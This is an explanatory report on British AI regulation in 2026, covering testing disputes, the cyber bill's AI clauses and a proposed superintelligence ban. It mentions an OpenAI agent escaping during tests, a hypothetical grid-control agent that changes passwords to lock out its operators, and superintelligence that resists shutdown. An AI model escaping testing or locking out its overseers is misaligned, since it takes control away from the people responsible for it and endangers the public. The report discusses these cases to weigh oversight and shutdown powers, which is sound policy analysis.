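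Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, built on the four principles he gave the committee. The two most demanding for developers would require them to report incidents rapidly and tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and to have independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", check how well they are managing those risks.

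According to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), the G20 leaders' summit is due in Manchester in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the G20's previous meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

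The G20 is a sensible place to try because its members include the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all frontier models. If both accepted the same duties, a developer would gain little by moving, and Britain would not have to confront the industry alone. Burnham also thought the companies might cooperate. He said some people in the labs were worried about the pace of development and had told the government that intervention was needed.

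However, G20 agreements are political commitments, and the group has no courts or inspectors to enforce them. Negotiations might settle what a British law contained and would make it less risky to pass, but Parliament would still have to pass it before a compact could bind companies in Britain.

The timetable is another weakness. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit, The Straits Times reported. In the meantime he was asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Byrne doubted that asking would be enough. He told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how the company used AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the labs would really accept the principles. Burnham replied that the principles had come from conversations with the labs.

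### What Parliament could require of AI sold in Britain

According to Constantin, Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. British law often works this way. A Japanese carmaker has to meet British safety standards to sell its cars in Britain, and Parliament needs no authority over the factory to require this. The Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on websites run from abroad if they have enough British users. Parliament could similarly forbid companies from offering a frontier model to British customers until an approved body has tested it. Most of the leading developers have staff or customers in Britain, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so there would be companies to regulate.

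Narayan's speech contains some evidence for Byrne's view. He recalled standing up to "the richest man in the world" and having "our British position upheld in practice". He was apparently referring to Elon Musk, whose company's chatbot, Grok, had let users make sexualised images of women. If pressure from Britain can get an American company to change an AI product, national rules can have some effect on a global industry.

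Rules on sales would not stop a company from training a dangerous model in California, or prevent an agent from escaping during tests there, as OpenAI's did in July. They would have little effect on a model that anyone could download, or on criminals who used one from abroad. Reynolds's argument therefore works well against a ban that Britain adopted alone, which is partly why ControlAI and PauseAI UK both want international agreements. It works less well against the law Labour promised, because that law was never supposed to eliminate the risks.

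### The fear of losing access to new models

Reynolds's most practical argument, which he made to the BBC, was that a law would be counterproductive if it meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models". A company might release a model in Britain late, or not at all, leaving British firms and public services with worse tools than their competitors. Or it might keep selling in Britain but stop giving AISI the early access it now gives voluntarily. Officials feared that even creating a new regulator could end that access, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cited.

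This is a serious argument, and recent cyberattacks have strengthened it. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. If hackers abroad could use a new model while British defenders waited for a regulator to approve it, a testing law might leave the country less safe for a time. Early access also gives the government some warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. AISI had recently found that two OpenAI tools could defeat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

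But Britain lost early access without having passed any law. In early September 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of the company's models, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier AI, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about it in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

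On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed that the White House had made such a request. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted an American official's reason: "Because they're American companies". Earlier in the year, the United States had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

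The hold on AISI did not last long. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would again receive models before release, and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep the access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The Telegraph credited his lobbying for the restored access. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

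Ministers can fairly say that good relations restored AISI's access within weeks, and that a quarrel over a British law might have made this harder. Their critics can reply that Britain lost access even though it had placed no duties on the companies. The episode shows that avoiding a law does not guarantee access, because the companies may have to put the White House's wishes first, but it does not show that a law would be harmless.

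If a British testing law had been in force in September, the White House would still have asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their models from AISI for the time being, and British law would have forbidden them to sell the models in Britain until AISI had tested them. They could have complied with both by launching in America first and in Britain a few weeks later. British customers would have waited longer, but AISI would have seen each model before it went on sale in Britain. Parliament could shorten the wait by setting AISI a deadline, accepting some American test results or letting cyber defenders use a model while the tests continued. A company might still decide that selling in Britain was not worth the trouble.

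### Whether Europe's AI Act has cost it models

The European Union's AI Act is a partial test of that last possibility. It has placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They do not have to give a model to a government tester before release, so the Act is less demanding in that respect than Labour's short bill would have been.

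Companies have released some AI products late in Europe. In 2024 Meta said that it would not offer a forthcoming model there because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. But its main complaint was about data protection law, and it still planned to release the model in Britain, which has very similar data protection rules. When OpenAI launched its video generator, Sora, that December, it left out both the EU and Britain, even though Britain had no AI law. These cases show that regulation can delay a release, but also that it is easy to blame an AI law for delays with other causes.

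When the AI Act's duties were about to begin, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice on how developers can comply, but Meta refused. Three of the leading frontier developers therefore accepted the rules rather than leave a market of about 450 million people.

The months since the Commission gained its power to fine are harder to interpret. Anthropic said in September that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Neither EU nor British customers could get the model, so its absence from the EU cannot be blamed on the AI Act. Reynolds's argument needs an example of a frontier model that is on sale in Britain but unavailable in the EU because of the Act. The threat of fines may yet produce one.

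Even if a company never leaves a larger market, it might still leave Britain, which has about 69 million people, because it would give up much less. That is a reason to keep British duties close to those that developers already meet in Europe or America, so that complying costs little extra.

### Growth, chips and relations with Washington

The worry about access reflects a wider plan for the economy, which Narayan described to Byrne's Business and Trade Committee in July (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said that Britain would concentrate on getting businesses and public services to use AI, and on a few kinds of AI in which it was already strong, such as drug discovery, rather than spend large sums of public money on building its own frontier language model.

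This means buying what Britain does not make. Narayan said the United States has 75% of the world's data centre capacity, while Britain "barely features on the table". One of his first acts as minister was to negotiate for 100,000 specialised AI chips. He also said the government's AI growth zones, areas where it speeds up planning permission for data centres, had supported more than £28 billion of private investment. Over about five years, he hoped to build "leverage" by finding more suppliers and making some things that other countries would need, such as chips for running AI models.

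On this view, a dispute with Washington in 2026 would come at the worst time, before Britain had anything to bargain with. Reynolds added that much of the race was about competition between the United States and China. A medium-sized country has good reason not to irritate the government that decides whether it gets chips and models.

The argument from growth is weaker against a narrow law than against a broad one. Labour promised to regulate "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, so British start-ups that build products on those models would have had no models of their own to submit for testing. Rules might also encourage businesses to use AI. Blair McDougall, a business minister who gave evidence beside Narayan, said that firms' use of the technology was "quite widespread but quite shallow", and that part of the problem was trust. Tests that the public trusted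 could help, although it is hard to say how much, and any delay to a useful model would be a drawback.

Narayan also told the committee that a sovereign country must be able both to get critical inputs such as chips and to shape technology according to its own values. Refusing to legislate may help Britain get chips, but democracies usually shape technology through legislation. If Britain has to build up leverage before it can pass a modest testing law, it is not yet sovereign by Narayan's definition.

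Washington also seems less likely to object to testing itself than it did in early 2025. The Star reported that by May 2026 the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that had some similarities to AISI's approach. By October, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the American government review their models before release. When the White House held models back from AISI, it argued that American officials should see them first. Washington would find it easier to accept a British law that let the American review go first, though it might still resent another country fining American companies.

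### Where Burnham and Reynolds differ

The prime minister and the business secretary both take the risks seriously and want to act with other countries, and neither has given a date for the promised bill. Their statements, made a week apart, are also formally consistent, because Burnham can want independent checks in every country while Reynolds opposes a duty that only Britain imposes.

Burnham and Reynolds differ in how urgent they make the problem sound and in how far they would compel companies to act. Burnham told MPs that the decisive choices would have to be made during Britain's period in the G20's leadership. He wanted outside experts to be able to check the developers' work, perhaps from inside their offices. Six days later Reynolds said that independent testing should stay voluntary. Yet if the G20 agreed to independent checks, Parliament would probably have to impose a duty like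 the one Reynolds had just rejected. If the United States refused to sign, Reynolds's fear of losing access would apply as strongly in late 2027 as in 2026. The plan Burnham's office published did not include a fallback.

Others in government were moving towards testing. Shortly before the BBC interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm, though she did not necessarily mean a legal requirement. According to Breese, ministers had been struggling since at least October to agree how far any rules should go.

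The government was more willing to regulate the organisations that AI might be used to attack than the companies that build frontier models. On the day of the Liaison Committee hearing, Burnham's office promised to pass the cyber bill, with an amendment committing the government to review whether the bill should cover its own services. Hospitals, water companies and data centres would face stricter reporting duties under the bill and larger fines for breaching it. In the same announcement, Burnham asked frontier AI companies to be "transparent and responsible".

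## Parliamentary debates and the proposed emergency powers over AI

In March 2026 twelve MPs proposed giving ministers the power to shut down data centres in an emergency caused by AI. They wanted to add this power to the cyber bill, but the bill went to the Lords without it. In October the government tabled its own clause, which would let ministers inspect and test the AI models that essential services depend on. Peers had asked repeatedly that year for a law on frontier AI, and this clause was the closest ministers came to offering one.

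### The Lords debates of January and June

lgonza credits ControlAI with leading the effort to secure two Lords debates on superintelligence and extinction risk, which took place in January 2026. By early May the committee that allocates backbench time in the Commons had also approved a Westminster Hall debate on the risks of advanced AI.

The Lords debated AI again on 4 June. Lord Holmes, the Conservative peer whose bill would have created an AI Authority, had secured an hour to discuss the case for an AI law covering every sector. According to Hansard (2026), he complained that ministers were waiting to see what happened while young job applicants were rejected without ever learning that AI had been used to assess them. He wanted Parliament to put principles such as transparency and accountability into law, and businesses to appoint officers responsible for their use of AI. Such a law could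 regulate an employer's recruitment software and still let frontier developers decide how to test a new model.

Other speakers did ask about frontier developers. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, asked the minister when the government would consult on AI regulation, whether it would regulate AI during development as well as in use, whether it would make testing before deployment compulsory for high-risk systems, and whether it accepted the case for an oversight body.

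Lord Watson of Invergowrie, also Labour, told the House that he supported ControlAI's campaign and asked why the government had dropped its 2024 commitment. He cited Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public because of its dangerous capabilities, and feared that a company more interested in profit would have released it. The Bishop of Hereford wanted guardrails at the point of development because the risks that experts warn about are not confined to one sector.

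Lord Tarassenko, who sits without a party, made the most specific proposal. He wanted to make AISI an independent body with functions set in law, including testing models before and after deployment. He warned that a future government that disliked AI regulation could otherwise repurpose or close it overnight. He had written a bill to prevent this, but it was not drawn in the ballot for backbench bills. Seven weeks later Burnham broke up the department that AISI belonged to. AISI survived, but the breakup showed that a prime minister can easily rearrange such a body without asking Parliament.

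Some peers thought Britain was falling behind the United States, though they disagreed about what the Americans had done. Alexander said that an executive order that week compelled developers to submit new frontier models for review. Lord Taylor of Warwick, who sits without a party, described the same scheme as voluntary and wanted Britain to make its own compulsory. Taylor's description fits later events better, because Google, Microsoft and xAI had each agreed to American reviews by October. If he was right, the United States had set up something much like AISI's existing arrangement, and the order was a weak precedent for a British testing law.

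Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, opposed regulation, arguing that it would burden one of the few growing parts of the economy and favour large firms that could afford compliance departments. He thought Anthropic's decision to let AISI evaluate Mythos showed that companies had commercial reasons to take safety seriously. Three months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, which weakened his example. Lord Markham, another Conservative, said Britain would be restricting only itself unless every country and terrorist group accepted the same rules.

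Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. She said ministers had written to 19 regulators in January asking how they would enable safe innovation with AI. She praised AISI and promised to fund it, but in her speech she did not respond to the idea of making it a statutory body, say whether testing would become compulsory, or give a date for a consultation.

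Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister who opposed a single AI regulator, then asked why the government had changed its mind since 2024. Lloyd answered that AI was a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understood their own sectors. But AI was already general-purpose when Labour made its promise, and the promise concerned only a handful of developers.

Lloyd also said that the cyber bill dealt with all kinds of hazard "instead of specifying particular risks of technologies". Within five months the government tabled an amendment specifically about AI.

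### New clause 12 and its definition of an emergency

The astronomer Lord Rees, who spoke on 4 June, worried less about a takeover by superintelligence than about the breakdown or sabotage of connected networks such as electricity grids. The MPs behind new clause 12 had focused on much the same danger. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, drafted the clause with ControlAI's help and tabled it on 18 March.

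Sobel (2026), in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, set three conditions for an "AI security or operational emergency". The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

1. there was a security or operational compromise in one or more of the relevant computer networks;
2. an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously;
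3. the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services or critical infrastructure, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The second condition is broad enough to cover a criminal gang that used a chatbot to attack hospitals, as well as an agent that had escaped its owner's control. But a data centre counts as using or deploying an AI system only if it makes the system available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services, so a model that its developer was still testing would probably not be covered. If the OpenAI agent that escaped from testing had attacked British power stations, the clause might have given ministers no power to act. Sobel tabled the clause four months before OpenAI disclosed the escape.

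In a qualifying emergency, the secretary of state could order a data centre to shut down an AI system or to close altogether. To prepare, data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line open to the government and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, a centre could not reopen until it had reported what went wrong and taken steps to prevent a repeat.

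Breaking these rules for data centres would be a criminal offence. If officials reasonably believed that someone was committing the offence or might be about to, they could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. Ministers would have been wise to include a duty to obey a shutdown order among the rules, so that disobeying one would be an offence.

The clause also set limits on ministers. Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the secretary of state would have to give Parliament a report explaining why, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. A company whose premises officials had closed could go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation. That right covered only the enforcement powers, so a data centre operator challenging the original shutdown order would have had to rely on judicial review, the ordinary procedure for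 contesting government decisions.

New clause 12 provided that regulations "may" confer the shutdown power, so even if Parliament had passed the clause, a reluctant minister could have chosen not to make the regulations and the power would not have existed.

The duty to report on the causes of AI emergencies was firmer. Ministers would have had to publish the first report within six months of the clause taking effect, and another every six months after that. Each report would have had to consider hostile uses of AI, the ability of autonomous systems to carry out cyberattacks, and the development of systems, including "superintelligent AI", that could compromise national security by themselves, "escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

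ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents this wording as a definition that could have made superintelligence a legal term for the first time. That overstates the clause, which describes a class of dangerous systems and includes superintelligent ones in it, but doesn't explain how to recognise them. Someone drafting a ban would still have needed a proper definition. However, the wording would have made ministers write twice a year about superintelligence as a possible cause of a national emergency, which was close to what ControlAI's supporters had signed up to.

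Eleven MPs co-sponsored the clause. Seven were Labour: Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman, John McDonnell, Samantha Niblett and John Whitby. The others were the Conservatives George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. No Liberal Democrat MP co-sponsored it, although a Liberal Democrat peer later took up the idea in the Lords.

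### From the Commons to the Lords

The press, including Computer Weekly, called the proposal a "kill switch". The Commons debated it on 16 June at report stage, when all MPs can propose changes to a bill. New clause 12 was one of more than a dozen new clauses debated together, on subjects from supermarkets to Chinese-made components. Sobel told the House that having data centres in Britain allowed the government to regulate them, and that most of the country's centres were in Greater London, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

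Amendment 6, a smaller proposal also before MPs, resembled the one PauseAI UK had been promoting. The amendment would have required the government's cyber incident team to share technical details with AISI within 72 hours of receiving a report of an attack that materially involved AI. It would have put no duty on developers and cost very little.

The government had enough votes to defeat any proposal it opposed. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that MPs voted 255 to 77 against a clause that would have made ministers publish a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology. The clause failed even though it had supporters in several parties.

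The bill that reached the Lords did not include the shutdown power, so the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed one there in September, the same month that Sobel introduced his separate bill to ban superintelligence. Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net" that could stop a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure. However, a British shutdown power would be of limited use against a system running in another country. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* welcomed the aim but said that British firms also needed to depend less on foreign technology.

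Some peers wanted the bill to do more, but Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, tabled amendments to narrow its definition of an incident. According to the list of amendments published by UK Parliament, the definition would have covered events likely to cause harm, rather than any event capable of causing it. This would have spared companies from reporting many trivial faults, but it might also have excluded some near misses, which are often the best warning that an AI system is unreliable.

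### The government's clause of October 2026

On 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". He added that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products.

The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government's stated purpose was to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would supply the details later in regulations, after consulting industry.

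*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models. Companies that refused could face sanctions.

The clause would reach developers through the bill's rules on critical suppliers, the firms whose failure could disrupt an essential service. Smith explained that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer, wherever the developer was based. The clause could therefore cover OpenAI or Anthropic because of who uses their models, but it would apparently not cover a developer whose models no regulated organisation in Britain used, however dangerous those models were.

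That limit may explain how ministers could table the clause in October and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, could still reject compulsory testing in December. The clause would let ministers demand tests of particular models that essential services rely on, whereas Labour's short bill would have covered the most powerful models, whoever used them. But if Smith's account is right, the government has asked Parliament for a power to compel some of the testing that Reynolds wanted to keep voluntary.

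The bill had not become law by 6 December. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November and made some of its own, which the Lords were due to examine on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). At this stage the two Houses normally discuss only the points they still disagree on. Even after the bill passes, most of the AI powers will need regulations before ministers can use them.

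### The two sets of powers compared

Sobel's clause was designed for the hours in which a disaster is happening, and the government's is mainly useful before and after one.

| | New clause 12 | The government's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Data centres in Britain, and AI systems they make available to the public or essential services | AI developers anywhere whose models regulated organisations depend on |
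| When ministers can act | In an emergency that meets all three conditions | Largely at their discretion |
| Inspecting developers | No | Yes |
| Testing models | No | Yes, or ministers can make the developer do it |
| Ordering a shutdown | Yes, of an AI system or a whole data centre | Not among the powers Smith describes |
| Penalties | Criminal offence for data centres that break the rules | Sanctions for companies that do not comply |
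| Checks on ministers | Report to Parliament within seven days and a debate; High Court review of enforcement | Consultation with industry before ministers make regulations |

The cyber bill would give ministers another way to order a shutdown, through national security directions. If a regulator had already named an AI developer as a critical supplier, ministers could probably direct it to withdraw or restrict a model. But this general power would not require data centres to install shutdown equipment or practise using it, as new clause 12 would have.

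### A runaway agent on the electricity network

Suppose a company running part of the electricity network uses an AI agent to balance supply and demand. An American developer made the model, and it runs in a data centre in west London. One January evening the agent starts disconnecting substations, and half a million homes lose power. The company's engineers cannot log in because the agent has changed the passwords.

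If ministers had made the regulations, this would be an AI emergency under new clause 12, because the agent is available to an essential service, has compromised the network's computers and is causing large-scale disruption. The secretary of state could use the secure line to order the data centre to turn off the agent. Closing the whole data centre would be a last resort, because it might also hold patient records or run a bank's payments. The staff would have rehearsed the procedure, so the agent might stop within minutes. Engineers could then start to reconnect the substations by hand. The secretary of state would have to explain the decision to Parliament within a week.

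But the minister would have no power over the developer. Other network companies might be using the same model, and nobody could make the developer explain the fault or check whether those companies' agents were about to do the same thing. If the model were running in Virginia, there would be no British data centre to shut down. The network company would have to cut its own connection to the agent, which it could do without a new law.

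The government's clause could have helped months earlier. Because the electricity network depended on the model, ministers could have brought the developer within the rules and made it test how the agent behaved when it controlled real equipment. A good test might have revealed that the agent would lock out its operators, and the network company could then have kept a manual override. The location of the computers would have mattered less, because the duty would have fallen on the developer. The developer could have ignored the British government only by accepting the sanctions or giving up its British customers.

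On the evening of the blackout, inspection and testing would be much less useful. Officials could demand the developer's help, but a company in California might take hours to find someone with the authority to act. Ministers would have to use a national security direction or rely on goodwill. The clause would be useful again the next morning, when inspectors could investigate what had gone wrong and order tests of every similar agent on the grid.

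Now suppose the agent had never been on sale and had escaped from a test in California before breaking into the network. New clause 12 would probably not apply, because no data centre had made the agent available to anyone in Britain. The government's clause might apply if the developer already supplied an older model to British utilities, but the regulations would determine whether ministers could then inspect its unreleased models. ControlAI and PauseAI UK worry most about this kind of incident, and neither clause clearly covers it.

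### Whether ministers would have too much discretion

Smith objects mainly that the government's clause gives ministers "very broad discretion" over the most economically promising technology of the age, with very little scrutiny. The government introduced the clause at the last stage at which the Lords could make substantial changes. Smith expected one day of debate, 26 October, to be the only real chance to examine it. The Commons had its own chance in November, but MPs usually have only a few hours for all the Lords' changes to a bill.

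Designating critical suppliers could also be unfair to some developers. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and Smith thinks one of them could become a critical supplier because a British energy company had built something on its model. The developer might have no contract with the company and not even know it existed.

Like Reynolds, Smith fears that regulation would delay British access to new models. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These figures support Smith less than they seem to, because Britain had no AI law and its delays must have had other causes. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a better measure of the effect of stricter European regulation. In both places, companies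 released about nine in ten models without such delays.

Ministers can defend broad powers by arguing that Parliament cannot list every necessary test in an Act. Three years ago, few people would have thought of testing whether an agent might lock engineers out of a substation. The government has promised to consult before it makes the regulations, and companies can challenge an unreasonable decision in court. The clause also requires a link to essential services, so ministers could not use it against a developer merely because they disliked its chatbot.

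This is a good argument for leaving the technical details to regulations, but not for leaving the safeguards to them. Parliament can reject regulations but can almost never amend them, so MPs who liked the tests but disliked the lack of an appeal would have to accept or reject the whole package. New clause 12 is short, yet it gives ministers drastic powers and specifies when they may use them and how soon they must explain themselves. The government could follow this example without making its own powers slower to use, by adding a duty to tell Parliament whenever it orders an inspection or a test, except for details that would help an attacker, and a right of appeal for developers.

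## The bill to ban superintelligence and the letter to Andy Burnham

Six weeks before the government tabled its clause on AI suppliers, Alex Sobel asked the Commons to let him introduce a far more drastic law, which would make it a crime to build superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Ministers refused to support his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on the day he introduced it, 8 September 2026, and without their support it has almost no chance of passing. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to back it. Their letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's campaign statement, which asks only for binding regulation.

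### Sobel's speech of 8 September

Sobel had been moving towards a ban for some time. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he argued that the promised bill should steer companies away from "uncontrollable superintelligence". In PoliticsHome in July 2026, four months after he tabled new clause 12, he urged ministers to treat superintelligence as a national security priority and to make AI safety part of Britain's G20 presidency.

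UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists Sobel's Ten Minute Rule motion between a ministerial statement on online safety and the Health Bill. Sobel told MPs that AI promised vast benefits for science and medicine, but that a superintelligent system would be "an entity in its own right", able to improve and copy itself and resist being shut down. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes him as calling it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". He added, "We need to take back control," borrowing the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the EU.

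The appeal to sovereignty was shrewd, because an MP who finds human extinction far-fetched may still dislike the idea of a system that no British authority can command. Sobel had good grounds for saying that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, but his account of what it would do once it escaped was more speculative, since nobody has built one.

The Commons gave him leave to introduce the bill, a decision listed in TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)* (2026). Pinsent Masons' report mentions no one speaking against it.

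The government answered the same day. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers did not think a ban was the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The clause they added to the cyber bill in October was probably one of these measures.

### ControlAI's draft of 42 clauses

An MP needs only a title and a short summary to introduce a Ten Minute Rule bill, and Parallel Parliament notes that the full text may not exist yet. In this case, MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported on 7 September that ControlAI had published a draft. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft is the campaign's own text, not an official parliamentary print, so Sobel could still change it.

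According to its long title, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would "prohibit the development, deployment, and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" and "establish monitoring and control powers". The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

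Most of the draft deals with what it calls precursors, the things a developer would need or build on the way to such a system. Computing power is one, and suppliers that ministers designate, such as large cloud companies, would have to record who buys it, how much and, if known, what for. The draft also lists four dangerous skills: breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. An AI system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use it "independently", with no more than nominal human involvement. The last precursor is automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors.

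| What the draft would forbid or punish | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Developing a superintelligence, deliberately or recklessly; deploying or operating one | Life imprisonment; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Deliberately automating AI research | The same |
| Ignoring the precautions that ministers set against dangerous skills | A fine, at a level that ministers would set |
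| Hiding information, obstructing inspectors or disobeying an official order | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| Failing to keep or report records of computing power | A civil penalty |

After a conviction for developing a superintelligence, the court would have to order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of the model and the equipment used to build it. Employees who took part could also be liable. Their only defence would be that they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

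The bill would give the home secretary the powers that AISI lacks. Inspectors could enter a developer's premises, demand access to any AI system and test it without letting the company watch. The home secretary could also order a company to suspend an activity that seemed likely to break the law. If a model's dangerous capabilities were approaching a level that threatened national security, an emergency direction could stop work on it for up to six months, even if the company had broken no rule.

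These powers have weaker checks than those in new clause 12. The home secretary would have to explain the renewal of an emergency direction to Parliament, but not the original order. The draft gives companies no right of appeal against a suspension or an emergency direction, so they would have to rely on judicial review.

The drafting also needs work. The clause that sets the fine for ignoring precautions cites the wrong subsection, one that obliges ministers to review their own assessment of the risks. Parliament's committees exist partly to catch such mistakes, but a bill reaches one only after passing its second reading.

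### An online shop in Leeds and a laboratory in London

ControlAI had told MPs that its bill was "surgical". The ban on superintelligence is fairly narrow, since no existing system can defeat the British state, but the rules on precursors are much broader. The draft treats any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of the four skills as an activity designed to facilitate superintelligence. Anyone who intentionally carries out such an activity commits the main offence, which carries a life sentence.

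A start-up might train an AI agent to run an online shop by itself, choosing the stock, setting the prices and spending the profits on advertising and more computing power. A successful agent would have the money-acquiring skill that the draft describes as the ability to obtain revenue or other assets "sufficient to acquire infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". If the start-up then trained a noticeably better version, its founders would, on a literal reading, have committed the most serious offence in the draft. Prosecutors would surely leave them alone, and a court might read the clause more narrowly, but a law about superintelligence shouldn't rely on prosecutors' discretion to exclude an online shop.

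Security research poses a more serious problem. Google DeepMind might want to train a model in London to find weaknesses in hospital computers so that the hospitals could repair them. A model that can do this without human help can usually break in as well. Under the draft, it is no defence that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind". ControlAI can reasonably answer that an attacker who stole the model could use it to break in, whatever Google's reason for building it. But the ban would leave British defenders dependent on tools developed in other countries.

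The draft applies only to work if a substantial part of it takes place in the United Kingdom, so it would not reach most of those countries' companies. A company that built a superintelligence entirely in California would commit no offence in Britain.

To address this, ControlAI proposes a separate set of duties for ministers. They would have to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide and, every six months, hold an international meeting of ministers on the subject and rehearse their emergency plans. A court could check that the meetings had taken place, but it would struggle to judge whether a reluctant minister had tried hard enough at them.

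### The second reading due on 13 November

The bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November. Like most Ten Minute Rule bills, it was unlikely to get a proper debate. On one Friday in July 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025), MPs blocked at least three backbench bills in a row by objecting, and the bills were put off to later Fridays.

There is no published account of what happened to Sobel's bill on the day. MPs almost certainly did not approve it. A vote for a ban the government opposed would have been major news, and it would have come up when Burnham answered questions about AI on 30 November and when Jonathan Reynolds rejected a new law six days later. Most probably, either the Commons ran out of time before reaching the bill or an MP objected. Sobel could then choose another Friday for it. The bill had not become law by 6 December.

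### The letter of 11 September and who signed it

ControlAI published the letter to Burnham three days after Sobel's speech. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that the letter asked him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement.

The signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, among them 15 former government ministers. Stan names Lord Butler, John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Lord Goldsmith, the former first minister of Northern Ireland Baroness Foster, and the broadcaster Baroness Benjamin.

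At least three of these five had already supported ControlAI's campaign statement. Butler and McDonnell are on its public list of supporters, and City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* named Goldsmith as one of the politicians leading that campaign. Unlike the statement, the letter asked Burnham to adopt a policy that Labour had never promised and that his government had rejected three days earlier.

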